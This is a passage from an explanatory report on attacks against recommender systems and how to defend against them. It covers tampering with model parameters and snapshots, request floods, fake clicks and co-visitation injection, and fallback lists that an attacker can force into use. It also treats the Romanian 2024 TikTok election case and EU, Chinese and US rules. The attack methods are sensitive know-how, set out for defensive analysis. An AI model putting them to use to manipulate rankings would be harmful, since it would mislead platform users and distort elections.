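Someone who breaks into the training system can choose which parameters to change, so the damage can exceed the averages for random flips. For example, an intruder could change the motorbike video's vector from (0.0, 0.9) to (2.0, 0.9) without creating any fake accounts. Ben's score for the video would rise from 0.09 to 1.69, far above his 0.72 for bread, and the video would also come first for Ana and Carla. Full retraining from a clean log would remove the change, but incremental training would start from the altered vector.

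An intruder could also add false records after the fake-account detector has checked the log, or alter saved snapshots so that a rollback restores a bad model. To protect snapshots, an operator can compute a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) when saving each one, store the hash on a separate system and refuse to load any file that doesn't match its hash. This detects changes made after the save, including accidental bit flips, but not changes made before it.

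### Floods of traffic

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests that the service can't respond to its real users. Recommendation requests suit this attack because each one can trigger retrieval and ranking over many candidates.

Suppose a site can produce 10,000 lists a second and normally receives 6,000 genuine requests. An attacker adds 14,000. If the site answers whichever requests it can, half of the genuine users get no recommendations, and many will try again and add to the load. The attack also distorts the log. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 lists go to real people, so a 4% click rate appears to fall to 1.2%. The operator can limit requests per account or address, use a model that needs less computation under heavy load, and keep the rejected traffic out of the training data.

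Outsiders often can't tell an attack from a fault. When tens of thousands of people reported problems with TikTok on 24 November 2026, some suspected a cyber-attack, but IBTimes UK's *TikTok Down in US and UK* (2026) found no evidence of one.

### Limiting the damage

Operators can test a new model before everyone depends on it, and they can prepare something to show when it fails.

| Response | What it preserves | What it gives up |
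|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Normal service for most users if the new model is faulty | Faster access to improvements |
| Automatic rollback | Personalised lists | What the model learned since the snapshot |
| Stored list for each user | A full page with some personalisation | New items and recent clicks |
| Simpler model | Personalised lists at a lower computing cost | Some accuracy |
| Popularity list | A full page, even without user data | Personalisation |

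In a staged release, the operator gives a new model a small share of traffic and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Fliggy, for example, tried COTTI on a quarter of its traffic before moving all users to it.

A small first stage of a rollout reveals only large faults. If the new model produces 1% of a million daily lists and users click on 4% of lists, chance typically moves the measured daily click rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A drop to 3% would be obvious within a day, but detecting a drop to 3.96% with reasonable confidence would take about two million lists, or seven months at that share of traffic.

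Models that update every few minutes leave no time for such a trial. Meta's Snapshot Validator instead tests each new version of an advertising model on held-out data before it receives any traffic. Meta reports that this reduced corruption of model snapshots by 74% in two years without slowing updates. A test of average accuracy could still miss an intruder's change that promotes one item, since it would barely affect the average.

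Automatic rollback loads the last good snapshot when a measure such as the click rate falls too far. ByteDance's experience suggests that a model one day old is often good enough. But an alarm based on clicks alone might remove a good model on a public holiday. Operators can keep a little traffic on the previous model to compare the two models over the same hour. Rollback can't repair a broken data feed, because the old model reads the same wrong features.

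If no version of the model works, the site needs a list of items that doesn't depend on the model. The subscription pages gave some YouTube users such a list in February, although they had to find those pages themselves. Blank home feeds appeared again in September on phones, computers and televisions. Mehta (2026) reports in *Blank YouTube homepage?* that YouTube confirmed the problem and offered a temporary workaround.

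Stored recommendation lists take little space. Fifty items for each of 15 million users come to about 6 gigabytes at eight bytes per item, compared with several terabytes for one of ByteDance's models. The lists have to be kept on separate machines from the model, or the same failure could remove them too. They suit a shop better than a live-stream platform, where most items would be gone within hours.

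A popularity list needs even less space and works for new users, but it is easy to manipulate, as the CoSimRec simulation showed. An attacker could plant false clicks first and then flood the site with requests to force it to fall back on that list. A list the operator prepared in advance from older, checked data would be safer than one based on live counts.

Clicks on a fallback list also enter the log. If the operator doesn't label these clicks, the next model will learn from a period when everyone saw the same popular items, and may overestimate how much people like those items.

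## Manipulation of working platforms and what the law requires

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments on public datasets. There appears to be no published estimate of how often commercial recommenders are attacked. Operators have little reason to disclose successful attacks, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The evidence comes mainly from platforms' own counts of fake activity, a few tests on live services, and investigations that followed a suspected attack.

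### What counts of fake accounts can show

TikTok (2024) published unusually detailed counts for Romania, where it has over 8.1 million users, around the presidential election of 24 November 2024.

| | September to 6 December | 5 to 14 December | 15 to 30 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake likes blocked | 45 million | 4.4 million | 5.3 million |
| Fake likes removed | 7 million | 0.6 million | 1.5 million |
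| Spam accounts blocked at creation | 400,000 | 34,000 | 116,000 |
| Fake accounts removed | 115,000 | 93,000 | 59,000 |

Fake engagement is common. By 6 December, TikTok had removed 115,000 accounts, equal to 1.4% of its Romanian users. An attack of the size Mao and colleagues studied, with 0.05% fake users, would need only about 4,000. But all the fake profiles in that experiment promoted one item, while the accounts TikTok removed may have sold followers, spread scams or done nothing yet. TikTok doesn't say how many of them affected anyone's recommendations.

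The counts also depend on how thoroughly TikTok searches for fake accounts. It removed about 9,300 a day from 5 to 14 December, compared with about 1,200 a day in the first period, if that period began on 1 September. Fake accounts may have become more common, or TikTok may have found a larger share of them. By 6 December, it had added more than 120 specialists to its Romanian election team.

In the first period, about 13% of the fake likes that TikTok caught had registered on the platform before it removed them. A model that trains online, like ByteDance's Monolith, could learn from such likes within minutes. TikTok doesn't say how long these likes stayed or whether its recommender used them.

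A platform's count of fake accounts leaves out the ones it misses, but an operator can estimate their number by comparing two detectors that work independently. Suppose one detector finds 1,000 fake accounts and the other finds 800, with 400 accounts on both lists. The second detector found 40% of the accounts on the first one's list. If it also found 40% of all fake accounts, there are 2,000 in total, 600 of which neither detector found. This estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same well-disguised accounts.

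Counts from an election period are also a poor guide to ordinary months. TikTok says in *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) that it expects attempts at deception to increase before elections.

A count of attacks on recommendations would be more useful than a count of fake accounts in general. Mao and colleagues suggest that operators watch for sudden changes in how often two items occur together in users' histories, especially when one of the items is obscure. A platform could publish how many of these changes it confirmed as attacks and how many recommendations each attack altered.

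### Tests on live services

Researchers have occasionally attacked working recommenders to see whether they could. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues showed that an outsider could pollute the personalised results of YouTube, Amazon and Google search. The attacker planted false activity in a real user's history, for example through a web page that made the visitor's browser send hidden requests to the service. The service then recommended content related to that activity. The attack needed no fake accounts, but each planted history affected only that user's results.

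Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, instead attacked the links between items by repeatedly visiting chosen pairs, as the twenty fake viewers did in the earlier cosine example. They worked out how to divide a limited number of fake visits among items and tested the attack on services including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

Later work on attacks, such as *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), still cites both studies. The two studies are evidence that these services were vulnerable at the time, but not that anyone with a commercial motive used the same methods. They are also weak evidence about the services today, because operators have since replaced their models and had years to fix the vulnerabilities.

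Research on detection also suggests that fake clicks are a practical concern. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey of poisoning attacks lists *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (2021), by Li, Li and five others. A detection study like this is weak evidence of how common attacks are, because the number it finds depends on the detector and the data the researchers choose, and doesn't give a rate for online shops in general.

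### The Romanian election of November 2024

The best-documented case of suspected manipulation concerns a Romanian presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist previously seen as a fringe candidate, won the first round with almost 23% of the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes sharp rises in engagement on Telegram and TikTok before the vote.

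Romanian authorities then declassified intelligence documents alleging that Moscow had organised a sprawling social media campaign for Georgescu (ABC News, *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*). On 6 December, Romania's constitutional court unanimously annulled the first round. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) explains that the judges relied partly on the intelligence findings and applied Romanian electoral law. They did not rule on whether TikTok's recommender had failed or whether TikTok had broken EU law.

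Officials also complained that Georgescu's campaign videos lacked the labels Romanian law requires on political material. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*, the officials said that other candidates had labelled their content properly and that TikTok did not intervene.

### Fake accounts in the campaign

TikTok first replied on 6 December that the networks it had found targeting the election were small and operated from within Romania. Only one, with 78 accounts, had mainly promoted Georgescu. Eleven days later the company reported a network of 4,453 accounts operating from Turkey, and by 7 January it had banned another 22,764 accounts that it considered part of the same network.

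| When TikTok acted or reported | Operated from | Accounts | Followers | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Romania | 22 | Not stated | Criticise the government |
| Late November | Romania | 78 | 1,781 | Promote Georgescu |
| Late November | Romania | 12 | 1,704 | Promote Mircea Geoană |
| December | Romania | 21 | 123 | Promote Nicolae Ciucă and his party |
| December | Moldova | 68 | 2 | Promote the Social Democrats |
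| December | Turkey | 27,217 | 70,800 | Promote the AUR party and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu |

The follower count for the largest network comes from VSquare. According to InfoRadar (2025), an information site of the Romanian defence ministry, TikTok removed this network only after the first round. A count published on election day would therefore have missed more than 99% of the accounts in the table.

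The network's size is a poor measure of its effect, because its accounts averaged fewer than three followers each and posted comments rather than videos. Comments could still have influenced recommendations if TikTok's model treated heavily discussed videos as more interesting, but nobody has published a measurement of this. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a fake-engagement company to post the comments, but said it didn't know who had directed the work or from where.

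Some suspicious activity came too late to affect the vote. Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* describes an account in Georgescu's name that was created on 26 November, two days after the first round, and immediately gained 15,000 followers.

### Real people in the campaign

Much of the alleged coordination involved real users, who aren't included in a count of fake accounts. According to Albert, DFRLab found that organisers used Telegram to send material to thousands of volunteers and told them to personalise it before posting. Varied posts are less likely to trigger filters for spam or repetition. Albert notes that such coordination isn't necessarily illegal. Because the posts and accounts are genuine, this kind of campaign is harder for a recommender to distinguish from a trend than one that uses fake profiles.

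In October 2026, prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman, with 874 acts of corrupting voters. According to HotNews' *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*, they accuse him of paying $290,225 to influencers who urged people to vote for a particular candidate. He allegedly sent most of the money as 868 virtual gifts to 105 TikTok users and the rest in cryptocurrency.

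Earlier official figures were much higher. Romania's intelligence service put his spending on votes for Georgescu at more than $960,000. It also said TikTok had confirmed payments of $381,000 over one month to users involved in promoting Georgescu. The charges, on which the court has not yet ruled, cover only the payments that prosecutors regard as corruption.

TikTok's gift system gave Peșchir a way to buy visibility. Viewers can send virtual gifts during a live stream, and the value of the gifts helps determine the stream's place in TikTok's rankings. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* published messages from the case file in which Peșchir proposed a channel that would stream recordings of Georgescu and that he would push to first place in Romania every day. Buying gifts could distort a popularity ranking without any fake accounts, because the platform sells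 the signal that the ranking uses. The messages don't show how many people saw Georgescu's videos as a result.

Georgescu is on trial in a separate case, whose outcome won't settle what happened on TikTok. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of discussing a plan to turn protests violent after the annulment.

### What the evidence establishes

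| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A paid network of fake accounts promoted AUR and Georgescu | TikTok's investigation | Reported by the platform, with little data for outsiders to check |
| TikTok's feed favoured Georgescu | A test by the campaign group Global Witness | Observed, but the cause is unknown |
| A businessman corrupted voters through paid influencers | Prosecutors' charges | Awaiting judgment |
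| Moscow organised the campaign | Declassified Romanian documents | Alleged |
| Fake activity caused the recommender to promote Georgescu | Inference from the other evidence | Not shown publicly |
| Recommendations changed the election result | Inference from the other evidence | Not shown publicly |

The Global Witness test, which comes closest to measuring the recommender itself, found that the "For You" feed gave Georgescu far more exposure than his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert considers it an open question how much of this came from malign actors and how much from ordinary users. A surprise winner attracts genuine curiosity, and DFRLab counted nearly two million Google searches for Georgescu's name on election night. A recommender that learned from this interest would have shown more of his videos even without manipulation.

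Dima (2026), in *Comisia Europeană*, describes a preliminary report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu. The committee was accusing the Commission of pressing platforms to censor political speech, so it had a reason to stress this. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that the report only partly reflected TikTok's answer and that Russian interference wasn't limited to one platform. TikTok's statement is also compatible with its admission that it didn't know who had directed the largest network, since a sponsor who used an intermediary could go undetected.

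Engagement is a poor proxy for votes. Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu as a candidate. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* studied suspect political accounts on TikTok during that campaign. Accounts linked to George Simion had about four times the average engagement of those linked to Nicușor Dan, but Dan won the runoff with 53.8% of the vote. The study did not measure how much of the engagement was authentic.

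TikTok could test the claim about the recommender more directly by replaying its November 2024 recommendations without the fake likes, comments and accounts, and counting how often Georgescu's videos would still have appeared. The result would be uncertain, because people's later clicks depended on what they had already seen, but it would be much better evidence than the number of accounts removed. Outsiders lack the data to run this test.

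### The Commission's proceedings

The European Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve its election data, and twelve days later it opened formal proceedings. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) says the proceedings cover TikTok's recommender, notably the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service", and its policy on political advertising and paid political content. For both, the Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt properly with the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

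The proceedings therefore concern how well TikTok assessed and reduced the risk. The Commission could find a breach without proof that manipulation changed the result, and proof of an attack would not be enough on its own. Opening a case doesn't prejudge the outcome, and the DSA sets no deadline for a decision.

In January 2026, the Commission was still collecting facts from all parties, according to HotNews' *Comisia Europeană continuă să „adune date” privind interferența TikTok în alegerile anulate*. It had extended the data order to cover the repeat election. TikTok had promised to improve how it detects and labels political accounts, and to provide more Romanian-speaking experts. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace unacceptably slow because the findings would arrive long after the votes they concerned.

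The investigation was still open in October 2026, and Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission was also using evidence from later elections elsewhere in the EU. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the Romanian documents showed massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots. This statement describes the Romanian evidence and is not a finding against TikTok.

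The Commission has meanwhile reached preliminary findings against TikTok on subjects other than manipulation by outsiders. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists findings on addictive design in February 2026 and on the protection of minors in July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns the recommender's repeated exposure of users to material about sadness or body image.

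According to Qazinform, one possible remedy in the November case is for TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. If the model then relied more on likes, the fake likes that vendors sell might have more influence.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

No law or guidance discussed here sets a numerical level of stability for recommenders.

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duty | Required level of stability |
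|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None stated; the provider declares its own accuracy |
| China's 2022 provisions | Providers of algorithmic recommendation services in mainland China | Review and test algorithms regularly | None stated |
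| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that choose to use it | Measure and manage risks | Chosen by the organisation |

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights. In each assessment, platforms must consider the design of their recommender and how intentional manipulation, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation, affects the risks. This description covers fake profiles.

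Loss of accuracy is a systemic risk only if it contributes to one of the listed harms, so a video site that keeps recommending last month's videos does not breach either article for that reason alone. It is less clear whether a seller's attack on a large online marketplace counts as a systemic risk, because the fundamental rights in the list include a high level of consumer protection. Smaller sites have no duties under these articles, even if they are easy to manipulate.

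Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has identified. It gives testing and adapting the recommender as one example, but doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many fake accounts to assume, or how large an effect is acceptable. If a platform reported that 1% fake users raised a target's hit ratio by half a percentage point, the article would give no direct way to decide whether that was good enough.

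The DSA also requires a yearly independent audit, but without a benchmark, an auditor can check that a company carried out a test and not whether the result was adequate. According to Albert, for example, TikTok's auditor KPMG said it had too little information to form an opinion on the company's management of these risks. KPMG wanted documents explaining the reasons or criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings.

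The AI Act is more specific about technical reliability. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The article covers several problems familiar from recommenders:

- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup plans are one way to achieve this.
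- If it keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs.
- Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.
- The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.

Most recommenders, including ordinary ones for videos, music and shopping, are not high-risk systems under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for recruitment, explicitly including the targeting of job adverts, so a recommender that selects which job adverts people see can qualify. Some systems that steer students' learning or assess people's creditworthiness also qualify. The list also includes AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but a general video feed doesn't have that purpose, even if someone misuses it during a campaign. In 2023, the European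 Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment described by The National Law Review in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Private companies' systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, although it can alter every recommendation.

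Even for a job site, Article 15 does not specify what consistent performance means. It requires the provider to declare accuracy but does not mention list stability, so a model that replaced half of each applicant's list every night might still comply. The Act directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap.

China's rules apply to recommenders much more widely. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover personalised feeds, rankings and search filters, among other uses. Providers must regularly review, assess and test their algorithms, models, data and results. They must also have procedures for monitoring security and responding to incidents. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register details of their algorithms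 with the authorities.

Article 14 of these provisions forbids providers from using algorithms to register fake accounts, generate fake likes or comments, or manipulate rankings in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. This article covers manipulation by the service itself. The general duties on testing and security apply to attacks by outsiders, but the provisions don't specify how much false activity a recommender must withstand.

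In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before deployment and to monitor it in use. Following an international standard, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Anyone applying this definition to a recommender has to specify the required performance, time and conditions, for example a hit ratio of at least 0.20 for seven days after training with up to 0.5% fake users.

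NIST's separate guide to attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, gives operators a common vocabulary for poisoning and describes the known defences and their limits. An operator can use it to decide which attacks to test, but following it does not guarantee that a recommender will resist them.
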